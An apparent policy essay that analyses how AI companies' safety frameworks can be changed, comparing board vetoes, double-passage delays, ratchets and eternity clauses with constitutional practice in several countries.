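OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the company's board a weaker role than Anthropic's board has. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a designee decides. Management appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Under the framework, management can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

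OpenAI's board can reverse a decision after it is made, but this differs from requiring the board's approval beforehand. If the directors are busy, badly informed or evenly split, a change that needs their approval fails, while a change they can only reverse survives.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under the existing text, OpenAI already expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a critical level. The rewrite may well tighten the rules. But a company that plans to revise a threshold's consequences as a model approaches it will do so when the commercial stakes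 are highest, and at OpenAI management makes that decision.

Google's clause is the vaguest of the three. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind dates to 17 April 2026, provides for a review at least once a year, after which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the updated version. The framework does not name these bodies or state that they must approve the update. In a separate report on its AI practices, Google (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases and a council on artificial general intelligence made up of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company. The council might be a suitable veto player, because Alphabet's directors are somewhat removed from the team that builds the models. But an outsider reading the framework cannot tell whose refusal would stop a change.

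### Who could hold the veto

Trustees without a financial stake are the obvious candidates for a body whose consent is required, though most of what they know about a model comes from the company that wants to release it. Anthropic must brief its trust regularly, but the right to call in outside reviewers is probably more valuable because it gives trustees a second source of information.

Staff have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They know the models well, and Anthropic promises to show at least 200 employees each Risk Report without redactions. But many own stock that gains value when the company grows, and management controls their jobs. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, managers can ordinarily reorganise a team without asking anyone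 outside the company, so giving one team a veto would offer little security. A secret ballot of all research staff would be harder to abolish. Anthropic already has a class of shares that gives employees votes on certain limited matters, so such a ballot is at least feasible.

Outside auditors can bring expertise and independence. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, it saw a private version and extensive unpublished data, and it publicly disagreed with the company on one point. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could not block anything. The company could make an auditor a veto player by providing that no loosening of the safety policy takes effect until the auditor confirms that the evidence supports it. The board would still choose the policy, since the auditor would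 judge only the facts.

Anthropic's own judgment also affects when the auditor gets involved. The company must commission a full outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, but it based this on expected models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain", as Zinner notes. Both statements can be true, so Anthropic can acknowledge reaching the threshold without owing a review of any existing model. In that case, the trust can request a review itself.

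Any of these veto players may come to think like the people they are supposed to check. An auditor who hopes for the next contract has a reason to be agreeable, and trustees may come to like and trust the managers. In its rules for outside reviewers, Anthropic addresses part of this problem by excluding organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with family or romantic ties to anyone there. It also warns against teams whose success depends entirely on continued work for AI companies. The trust has a different safeguard, which is that it appoints its own members. According to Anthropic, the trust chose Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Self-appointment makes it harder for management to pack the trust, but it also lets trustees with a mistaken view choose successors who share it.

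A veto player can also be too obstructive. A trustee might hold up a harmless correction until the board gives way on something unrelated. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, this kind of bargaining makes unanimity slow and difficult to reach. An auditor might refuse too often because it would share the blame for a disaster but gain nothing from a useful product. The company can limit both problems by requiring veto players to give written reasons that concern only risk and to decide by a deadline. If a veto player misses the deadline, the stricter rule should stay in force, so that the player could not let a loosening through by doing nothing.

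Vacancies are a more ordinary problem. Two of Anthropic's first five trustees left, in December 2023 and April 2024, and the trust did not replace them immediately. In the worked example, five trustees accept a loosening with probability 0.68. With two seats empty, a rule that requires three votes needs all the remaining trustees to agree, and the probability drops to 0.22. If the rule requires only a majority of those in office, the probability is 0.65, but after two more departures a single trustee would decide. A consent rule therefore needs to set a minimum number of serving trustees and bar any loosening while the trust has fewer.

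## Delays, second votes and cooling-off periods

A second body is useful only if the company can find people who are independent and well informed. A delay is easier to arrange, because the same directors can vote both times. Several constitutions require double passage, in which a change must be approved twice, with an interval or an election between the votes.

### Sweden, Finland and Virginia

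Sweden relies on time more than on large majorities. Under *The Instrument of Government* (Riksdag 2024), the core of the country's constitution, the parliament, or Riksdag, must pass any change to fundamental law twice in identical wording, with a parliamentary election between the two votes. Neither vote needs a special majority. The proposal must first reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, so the public has time to hear about it before voting.

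A third of the Riksdag's members can also force a referendum on a pending proposal, held on election day. The referendum can defeat the proposal but not enact it. The Riksdag cannot keep two conflicting proposals pending at once.

Finland combines delay with a higher threshold. Under Section 73 of its constitution (Constitute Project, *Finland 1999 (rev. 2018)*), parliament first votes by simple majority to postpone a proposal until after the next election. The new parliament must then adopt it "without material alterations" by two-thirds of the votes cast. If the sitting parliament declares the proposal urgent by five-sixths of the votes cast, it can adopt the proposal by two-thirds without waiting for an election. Anckar (1988) calculates in *Evading Constitutional Inertia* that 34 members of the 200-seat parliament can block urgency and 67 can defeat the proposal itself.

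Virginia requires an election, rather than a set number of months, between the legislature's two votes on an amendment. According to Ballotpedia, a general election for the House of Delegates, the lower house, must fall between the two sessions that approve the amendment, which then goes to a referendum. The legislature first approved an amendment on redistricting on 31 October 2025, four days before election day but six weeks after early voting began. It approved the amendment again in January, and voters accepted it in April by about 51.7% to 48.3%, according to PC Patriot's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting amendment vote*.

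On 8 May 2026 the state's supreme court voided the result by four votes to three. The majority held that a general election includes early voting, so more than 1.3 million people had voted before the legislature acted. The dissent, quoted in the Miami Herald, relied on the constitution's provision that delegates are elected on a particular Tuesday in November. On that reading, four days' notice would have been enough. A minimum interval like Sweden's would have ruled out such a late first vote under either reading.

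### What waiting adds to a vote

According to Anckar, Finland's constitution-makers wanted to prevent sudden changes, allow careful consideration and give voters a say through the election. A higher threshold does none of this, because it only requires more agreement among the same people on the same day. A delay also allows time for new evidence, which matters more for AI than for most constitutional questions.

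A second vote makes a loosening less likely to pass if the directors' shared mood can change between votes. In the earlier example of seven directors, a single majority vote passed a loosening 62% of the time, and requiring six votes only lowered this to 53%. If the board must instead pass it twice by simple majority, and the mood at the second vote is independent of the mood at the first, the chance falls to 0.624 × 0.624, or 39%. If the mood always lasts until the second vote, the chance stays at 62%.

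By the second vote, an AI company's board will know more and outsiders will have had time to object. These are better reasons for delay than the hope that the board's mood or membership will change. The mood may well last, since commercial pressure does not fade in a few months, and the membership will stay the same unless somebody replaces directors in the meantime.

If Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had required two board votes nine months apart, with the first on 24 February, the old text would still have been in force on 10 November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its automated-research threshold. The directors would then have had to decide whether to confirm weaker security requirements just as those requirements were becoming relevant. They might still have confirmed them, but they could not have treated the question as remote.

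The Virginia case is clear evidence that double passage can block a change, including one that a narrow majority of voters wants. The court stopped the amendment over its timing, not its merits, so the case isn't evidence that delay improves decisions. Finland's record is also inconclusive on that question, because its parliament so often used the fast route.

### How far AI moves during a delay

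The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would rise by about 10.5 points during a nine-month wait and 3.5 points during a three-month wait. The index measures general capability rather than danger, but a rule written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly.

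Delay also holds up improvements. If each of the four revisions that followed Anthropic's February rewrite had been delayed nine months from the date it actually took effect, all four would still have been waiting in early December, including the April amendment that let the trustees request outside reviews. A company that used Sweden's interval for every change would often be working under a text that its own experts considered out of date.

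The wording rules also make amendments harder. Sweden requires identical wording in both votes so that legislators cannot put one text before the public and adopt another. If a company did the same, correcting a faulty test definition during the waiting period would restart it. Finland bans only "material alterations", which is more practical as long as someone other than the proposer judges what is material.

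A company might also try to get around the delay by always keeping a proposal to loosen its policy pending, so that it could adopt the change when convenient. A rule like Sweden's bar on conflicting proposals would stop it from keeping several alternatives in reserve, and an expiry date would stop it from holding one indefinitely.

### What could replace the election

In Sweden and Virginia, the people who will live under a constitutional change can vote out its supporters before the second vote. The nearest equivalent in a company seems to be a board election between the two votes. But the voters are stockholders, who may reward directors for loosening a costly rule. Waiting for a board election would be more useful at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors, than at a company whose investors elect them all. Even at Anthropic, the trustees could reappoint the same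 people.

Between the two votes, the company could publish a risk report that applies both the old rule and the proposed one to its current models and lists the safeguards that would disappear. This would bring evidence to the second vote rather than new decision-makers. Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so waiting for the next one would add a delay of at most six months, or about 7 index points. However, the company writes the report and may present its own proposal favorably.

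An outside review would correct for that. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 5 November, which suggests that about three months is realistic. The second vote should take place only after the waiting period has ended and the review has been published. Otherwise, the company could let the period run out without giving the reviewer what it needs. Sweden's constitution has a weak version of this requirement. The Riksdag must obtain an opinion from the Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges, before it passes certain laws. But it can skip this step if the delay would cause serious harm, and a law passed without the opinion is still valid.

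For most changes that loosen a safety policy, a minimum delay of three months with a published comparison and an outside review seems better than a nine-month delay alone. The shorter delay would remove the chance to replace the decision-makers, though a company election provides that chance only imperfectly.

### Duties to explain a change afterwards

Recent laws on frontier AI require companies to explain changes to their safety policies, which the laws call frameworks. California's SB 53 places this duty on large frontier developers (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, repeats the California duty almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Europe,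 the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Open to companies that choose to sign |
| Which changes count | "Material" modifications | "Material" modifications | Any update |
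| What the company must produce | The modified framework and a justification | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework, with a version number, a date and a changelog saying how and why it changed |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within five business days of the update being "confirmed" |
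| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it |

None of the three requires a company to wait before a change takes effect. Under the American rules, a company could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms the next day and publish its justification on 31 March. It would have to publish a transparency report with the model, including a summary of its risk assessments. Outsiders might notice from that report that something had changed, but they could not object before the release.

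The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines an update under the European code as "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The AI Office therefore learns of the decision after the company has made it. The public may learn less, since the company must publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code also requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. This is the closest provision to a waiting period in the three texts, but it appears in the rules for creating a framework and does not clearly cover later updates.

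A duty to publish can still discourage a bad change, because directors know they will have to defend it. New York also backs the duty with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The same penalties apply to companies that breach their own frameworks, which makes ignoring a rule riskier than changing it openly. Critics would have a chance to affect the outcome only if the company published the proposed text and its reasons before the final vote.

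### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses any new frontier model to help build that model's successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to create more capable systems, which then do the same. Amodei includes such speed limits among five principles he proposes for legislation.

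The 14-day wait delays the use of a model but doesn't change how the policy can be amended. No second vote is held when the wait ends, and the model can be used on day 15 even if nobody has learned anything new. The company could also shorten the wait immediately. Double passage, which requires a change to be approved twice, would protect the wait only if it covered changes to the rule that sets it.

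At the average rate of progress, 14 days corresponds to only about half a point on the Epoch index. The effect would grow if development sped up, as in the runaway case that worries Amodei. A two-week pause adds about 8% to a six-month development cycle but doubles a two-week one. If each generation had to help build the next, the rule would allow at most 26 generations a year.

Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times interprets the shorter wait as a sign of competitive and investor pressure. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

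### Emergency routes

Any delay long enough to matter will sometimes be dangerous, so Sweden and Finland both let a five-sixths vote shorten the process. In Sweden, five-sixths of the parliament's Committee on the Constitution can waive the nine-month minimum, but the election and the second vote are still required. In Finland, parliament can skip the election with five-sixths of the votes.

Finland's urgent route became the normal one for a large class of laws. The constitution allowed parliament to pass "exception laws", which departed from the constitution without changing its text, if it used the procedure for constitutional amendments. Between 1919 and 1974 parliament passed 768 laws by that procedure, and 657 of them were exception laws, according to Anckar. Most of these used the urgent route. In 1945, when the country was recovering from war, 27% of all new laws went through the amendment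 procedure.

Urgency also became routine. For 62% of the exception laws passed between 1919 and 1978, the official documents gave no reason for using the special procedure. In 1978–1985, almost half of the exception laws affecting fundamental rights extended, changed or cancelled earlier exceptions, up from 16% in the 1930s.

Anckar nevertheless defends the system. Most exceptions concerned property rights, nearly all parties had to agree to the urgent ones, and the laws helped Finland compensate for war damage and resettle refugees. The current constitution permits only a "limited derogation".

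Requiring a five-sixths vote to declare a change urgent is a weaker safeguard in a company than in Finland. In Finland, that vote normally needed support from parties that opposed the government, but a board has no organised opposition. On a board of seven, five-sixths means six votes, a requirement that would rarely stop directors from loosening the policy when they think alike. An urgency vote should therefore need the consent of someone outside the board, such as the trustees.

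Anckar suggests reserving the urgent route for exceptions and the slow route for lasting amendments. A company could follow this by letting an urgent decision suspend a safeguard for one model and a fixed period, such as 30 days, with the reasons published on the first day. Renewing the suspension would require the same consent, and only double passage could change the permanent text. This would help if, for example, a safeguard stopped hospitals from using a model to repair their systems during a cyberattack.

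A rival's new release is a poor reason to treat a change as urgent, because such releases are frequent in a competitive industry. If a company adopted a double-passage rule but kept an exit clause tied to rivals' behaviour, such as Anthropic's 2024 footnote, it would have to wait nine months to change the policy's text but could use the clause to lower the safeguard immediately.

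## Rules that allow tightening but not loosening

A delay or supermajority requirement that applies to every change makes a safety policy harder to tighten as well as to loosen. A non-regression rule, also called a ratchet, lets a company tighten its policy through the ordinary procedure but restricts loosening. The strictest version bans loosening. A milder one allows loosening only through a more demanding procedure, such as two votes three months apart when a single vote is enough to tighten. Another version lets the company replace a safeguard if it can show that the new one protects people at least as well.

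### Ratchets in environmental and social law

The US Clean Water Act requires factories and sewage works to have permits that limit the pollutants they discharge. Section 402(o), which Congress added in 1987, generally bars regulators from loosening those limits when they renew or change certain permits. It lists exceptions, most of which would make sense in a safety policy.

| Exception in section 402(o) | Possible equivalent for an AI company |
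|---|---|
| The plant has changed materially and substantially since it received the permit | The company has withdrawn the feature that created the risk |
| New information would have justified a looser limit at the time; revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count | An experiment shows that the model helps weapon-makers less than the company feared |
| The regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law | The threshold contains a calculation error |
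| Events outside the plant's control make a looser limit necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available | The only supplier of a security tool has closed |
| The plant has received one of several variances that the Act provides for | An outside body has granted an exemption |
| The plant installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still missed the limit | The company built the safeguard and ran it properly, but it fell short |

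In the last case, the limit may be loosened only to the level the plant actually achieved. No exception allows a limit that is looser than current national standards for the industry or that would cause the river or lake to violate its water quality standard.

The last exception would have been useful in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its requirement for security against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time without something like a pause. Under a rule modelled on the Clean Water Act, Anthropic would first have had to build what security it could, and the requirement would then have fallen to the level it reached.

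Article 23 of Belgium's constitution guarantees a life in keeping with human dignity, including rights to social security, legal aid and a healthy environment. The article doesn't mention weakening these rights, but the Constitutional Court has derived a "standstill" duty from it. Parliament may not significantly reduce the protection that existing law offers unless reasons of general interest justify the reduction.

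The court applied this test to legal aid in judgment 77/2018. A 2016 law had introduced charges of €20 for the appointment of a lawyer and €30 for each set of proceedings, and many people who had previously paid nothing now had to pay them. The court compared their position before and after the law and found a significant reduction. It annulled the charges because the government's reasons, which included discouraging needless lawsuits, did not justify them. The comparison was fairly easy because the law took something away and gave the same people little in return. But because the test covers only significant reductions, parliament can make a series of small cuts if a court compares each law only with the one before it.

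The trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom uses a fixed baseline instead. Article 391 forbids either side to weaken its environmental or climate protection below the level in place at the end of 2020, if this affects trade or investment between them. Failing to enforce the rules effectively also counts as weakening protection. A side that raises its standards in 2025 may therefore return to the 2020 level later, whereas under the Clean Water Act the floor can rise with each new permit.

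### Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve

In Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" ASL-3, its existing set of protections against weapons misuse and model theft. These include classifiers (small AI systems that flag dangerous requests), access controls and tests by hired attackers. The specifics may change, but the company must keep "equally or more robust measures" and publish updates in its Risk Reports.

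The baseline for this promise is unclear. The classifiers must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a fixed floor like the 2020 level in the trade agreement. But the promise to keep equally robust measures "over time" could mean that each improvement raises the floor. Suppose the first classifier let through 10% of attacks and its successor lets through 2%. Anthropic could return to 10% under a fixed floor but not under a rising one.

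Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 also leaves an earlier loosening in place. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must cover. It can therefore keep the promise without protecting against them.

No outsider has to confirm that a replacement is equally robust, since the yearly outside review covers only procedure. The company may also depart from measures described in a Risk Report if it reports noteworthy changes and makes a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This resembles the Belgian test, except that no court applies it. Williams and Freund complain more generally that Anthropic is "grading its own homework". The board could also delete the whole promise after consulting the trust.

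A rule against loosening a written safety policy does not guarantee that the company follows the policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking classifiers and the logging on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came neither from its own teams nor from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the protections were already weaker in practice than on paper when Anthropic promised in February 2026 to maintain them. A non-regression rule for safety policies should, like the trade agreement, count poor enforcement as a loosening.

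### One safeguard dropped and two added

Water regulators can tell which of two permits is stricter by comparing how much of a pollutant each allows. AI safeguards have no common unit, so a change that removes one safeguard and adds others is hard to classify as tightening or loosening.

Suppose a company uses a classifier that stops 90% of the public's dangerous requests to a model. Approved users, such as biologists, are exempt from the classifier, but staff check their work by hand and stop 75% of their dangerous requests. The company now proposes to add a second classifier, which would raise the share stopped among the public to 98%, and to replace the manual checks with automated monitoring, which would stop 50% of dangerous requests from approved users.

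Whether this is a loosening depends on who makes the dangerous requests. If approved users make a share x of them, the old package lets through 0.10(1 − x) + 0.25x of them and the new one 0.02(1 − x) + 0.50x. The new package is looser when x is above about 0.24.

| Share of dangerous requests from approved users | Let through by the old package, per 100 | Let through by the new package, per 100 |
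|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| 24% | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 40% | 16.0 | 21.2 |

The company will rarely know accurately what share of dangerous requests comes from approved users. If these users are experts whose successful requests do five times as much harm as other users', the new package raises the harm score from 21.5 to 26.8, even when they make only 10% of the dangerous requests. A company that wanted the change could justify it by assuming a low share and treating all requests as equally harmful.

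An alternative test compares safeguards route by route. Under it, the proposal is a loosening because it weakens protection against approved users, whatever it does elsewhere. American air pollution law offers a precedent. When the Environmental Protection Agency replaced an hourly ozone standard with an eight-hour one, it released some areas from older controls, including certain permit rules for new factories. A federal appeals court held in *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2006) that the law's ban on backsliding protected those controls, even though the new standard was generally stricter. Comparing route by route is harder to manipulate than adding up estimated harms, but it can block an exchange that would make people safer.

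### Looser, or better aimed?

Anthropic's changes to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 raised the same question in practice. When its biology classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that almost all biology questions triggered fallbacks at launch. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate permitted from restricted content. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests, mainly because the classifier now flags fewer harmless questions.

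The two titles classify the change differently, and the 85% figure doesn't show which is right. If the old classifier flagged 100,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 15,000, the new one might still catch all 50, which would leave protection unchanged. It might also catch only 40 and miss ten that the old one caught, with almost the same total number of fallbacks. Restrictions on sensitive fields such as virology remain, which supports Anthropic's description, but deciding between the titles requires knowing how many dangerous requests get through.

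The May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold, which now requires that a model can stand in for scarce experts, looks more like a loosening. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as The Next Web describes it, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. The old threshold required greater damage, so the models might not have met it either. Anthropic could check this by applying both wordings to the same models and publishing the results.

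The best way to compare an old safeguard with a new one is probably to attack both with the same methods. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used an automated system to meet its goal of finding at least as many ways past its weapons classifiers as the outside participants in its bug bounties. Running that system on both versions before a change would help show which is stronger. It should not be the only test, because a company can tune a new safeguard to its own attacks. Mowshowitz reads the Risk Report as showing that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new attacks than Anthropic's other sources.

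An outside assessor should therefore judge whether a package is looser, using tests it can repeat or extend. If the evidence leaves real doubt, the company should treat the change as a loosening. That would put the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the information.

### The incentive to promise less

A company that can never withdraw a promise has a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for weakening its rules, agrees, arguing that rules nobody may ever relax can never be strict in the first place. He still wants companies' rules to be much harder to change, especially when a company is about to cross a threshold.

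Karnofsky's account suggests that the effect is real. He saw the first RSP as an early version that Anthropic would revise, and writes that he would have sought a far less ambitious one if he had thought about later changes as the policy's critics do. He wrote this while defending the February 2026 rewrite, and hindsight may have affected his memory, but his account is still good evidence of how the designers of such policies think.

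Even a well-meaning company might decline to promise a safeguard that it can't later remove. Suppose it is considering a safeguard for the next five years. The safeguard has a 70% chance of being useful and worth 2 units a year to the company, counting the value it places on safety, and a 30% chance of being useless and leaving the company 6 units a year worse off. The company will learn which after one year. If the promise is irreversible, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, so the company does not make it. If the company can drop a useless safeguard after the first year, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6, or 5.2, and the promise is worth making.

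Fable 5 illustrates the benefit of being able to loosen safeguards. Anthropic said in June that it was starting with more conservative safeguards and would improve them over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If a rule had prevented the company from loosening its launch settings, it would have had a strong reason to block less biology from the first day.

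Factories have less room to avoid the Clean Water Act's ratchet by promising little at the start, because regulators write their permits. An AI company writes its own first policy, so its incentive to promise less would weaken if a law or an outside body set the starting level.

Without such a body, a company could apply the ratchet only to measures already in force, as Anthropic broadly does with ASL-3. By then it knows how burdensome they are and whether they work. But this leaves promises about future models unprotected. Such a ratchet would have let Anthropic drop the commitment to pause, because the February 2026 rewrite left existing safeguards unchanged. The ratchet also gives companies a reason to call every new safeguard a pilot. A fixed trial period would limit this if, at the end, the company had to either lock in the safeguard or publicly explain why it was dropping it.

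A lock that expires automatically could protect promises about the future without making them permanent. When the lock expires, the safeguard should stay in force until the board votes to change it; otherwise the company could loosen its policy by doing nothing. The length of the lock also matters. A two-year lock on the original commitment to pause would have ended in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped the commitment. A three-year lock would have lasted until September 2026 and forced the company either to keep the commitment or to break its own rule openly.

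A company might accept a longer lock if it included exceptions like those in the Clean Water Act, since new evidence could then justify loosening the rule but a rival's release could not. For less important safeguards, a duty to explain changes may be enough. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues proposed changes to the ASL-3 measures, people often objected that Anthropic would have to justify them in its next public report. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk without binding the company.

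## Unamendable clauses and courts that review amendments

A strict non-regression rule bans loosening, but whoever adopted the rule can usually repeal it. An eternity clause is meant to prevent repeal as well, by declaring certain principles unamendable however large the majority that wants to change them. Such clauses have become common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, finds them in 17% of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013.

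### Germany's eternity clause

Amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, normally requires the agreement of two-thirds of the members of both the Bundestag, the parliament, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Our Constitution* explains that under Article 79(3), no majority can change the country's division into federal states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. According to the French Senate's *Constitutional Core Areas and European Law*, the clause was originally meant to prevent the return of a totalitarian regime.

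The Federal Constitutional Court has read the clause narrowly. In 1998 parliament amended the right to an inviolable home so that the police could bug homes when investigating particularly serious crimes. Several people complained that this violated human dignity. The court upheld the amendment in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004), holding that parliament may limit or even abolish a basic right as long as the principles of Articles 1 and 20 survive.

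But the court also held that human dignity protects a core of private life, which the state may not invade however serious the crime. If the police unexpectedly record something within that core, they must stop listening and delete the recording. The court read this limit into the amendment, then found parts of the implementing statute unconstitutional because they lacked the necessary safeguards. The amendment survived, but it gave the state less power to eavesdrop than parliament had wanted. The court did not strike down any amendment in the clause's first 75 years.

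The clause binds parliament more tightly than it binds the German people. In a 2009 ruling on the Treaty of Lisbon, the court reasoned that the people had given their representatives no mandate to change the protected principles (*Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law*, 2009). Germany could join a European federal state only by adopting a new constitution.

### India's basic structure

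India's constitution has no eternity clause, so its Supreme Court had to find a limit on amendments elsewhere. In *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007), the court recounts how it did so. In the 1950s and 1960s Parliament amended the constitution several times to protect land reforms from landowners' lawsuits. In 1967 the court held by six votes to five that Parliament could not take away fundamental rights even by amendment. Parliament responded with an amendment declaring that it could.

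Thirteen judges considered that response in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973). They overruled the 1967 decision but held, by seven to six, that Parliament could not use its amending power to alter the constitution's "basic structure". Parliament still got most of what it wanted. The court upheld the amendment on fundamental rights and struck down only a provision that stopped judges from checking whether a law served its stated social policy.

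Basic-structure review, as lawyers call this power, has no fixed list of protected features. Under a test from a 1975 case, the court considers a feature's place in the constitution's scheme, its purpose, and what would happen to the constitution without it. In that case, a lower court had set aside Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election for corrupt practices. While her appeal was pending, Parliament amended the constitution to declare the election valid, but the Supreme Court struck down the clauses that did so.

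India's Parliament tried to end such review during the 1975–1977 state of emergency. A 1976 amendment declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on the amending power and barred every court from questioning an amendment on any ground. A textile company whose mill the government had nationalised challenged both clauses, and the Supreme Court struck them down in *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1980). The majority reasoned that the power to amend the constitution does not include the power to destroy it, and that a body with limited power cannot use it to give itself unlimited power.

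India's Parliament could also get around fundamental rights without rewriting them. In 1951 it created the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that nobody could challenge for violating those rights. The list began with 13 land-reform laws. By 1995 its numbering had reached 284, and many of the additions had nothing to do with land. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that it could review laws added since *Kesavananda*. An exemption can therefore weaken a protected principle without changing its wording.

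### A delegated power and its limits

When two rules of equal rank conflict, the newer one normally prevails, but Roznai argues that an old constitutional clause can defeat a new amendment because the two do not have equal rank. The people who establish a constitution exercise what he calls primary constituent power. The bodies that amend it have only a secondary power, which the founders delegated to them and which they hold as trustees. They may amend the constitution but not destroy it or replace its basic principles, even if the text sets no such limit.

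Critics object that the conclusion does not follow, since founders could delegate the power to change everything. Roznai replies that an agent is never the equal of the principal. His reply supports enforcing the limits that founders wrote down. It is less convincing where they wrote an amendment rule without exceptions, because they may have intended to allow any amendment.

The theory also implies that an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, since those who pass it have no more authority than those who later want to repeal it. In 1861 the US Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred Congress forever from abolishing slavery in the states. The states never ratified it, but on Roznai's view a later amendment could have repealed it even if they had. Bangladesh's parliament added an eternity clause by amendment in 2011, and the country's High Court struck it down in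 December 2024.

Most eternity clauses protect other provisions but not themselves, so parliament can repeal the clause first and then amend the principle it protected. Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable. In 1989 parliament removed it from the list of unamendable principles by amendment, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change.

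Some lawyers accept that parliament may repeal an eternity clause and then amend what it protected, provided it takes the two steps separately. Others would allow both in a single act, since the result is the same. Roznai rejects both views because a clause that parliament can delete by the ordinary amendment procedure protects almost nothing. He wants courts to treat every eternity clause as protecting itself, but he also advises drafters to write this into the text, which is much safer.

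### Objections to giving judges the last word

Whoever decides what belongs to the core gains a power that elected politicians cannot easily overrule. Indian politicians objected to this at once. A member of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, asked whether the government would nullify a ruling that "undermines the role of Parliament" (*Supreme Court judgement in the Minerva Mills Case*, 1980). Medina, in *Constitutional Identity*, quotes a similar complaint from the American judge Richard Posner, who found it "amazing" that a court would stop Israel's parliament, the Knesset, from repealing its own Basic Laws.

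Medina points out that the Knesset, which the government largely controls, can change Basic Laws by a simple majority, so it may have a conflict of interest. The easier a constitution is to amend, the stronger the case for outside review. The same reasoning applies to a company whose board can rewrite its safety policy in one vote.

Israel's Supreme Court acted on such concerns on 1 January 2024, when it struck down, by eight votes to seven, an amendment to a Basic Law that stopped courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. Twelve of the 15 judges held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases. Roznai's theory fits this ruling poorly because the Knesset both writes and amends the Basic Laws, so there is no separate founder whose mandate it could exceed. The judges were also ruling on a limit to their own powers, which is awkward even if they were right.

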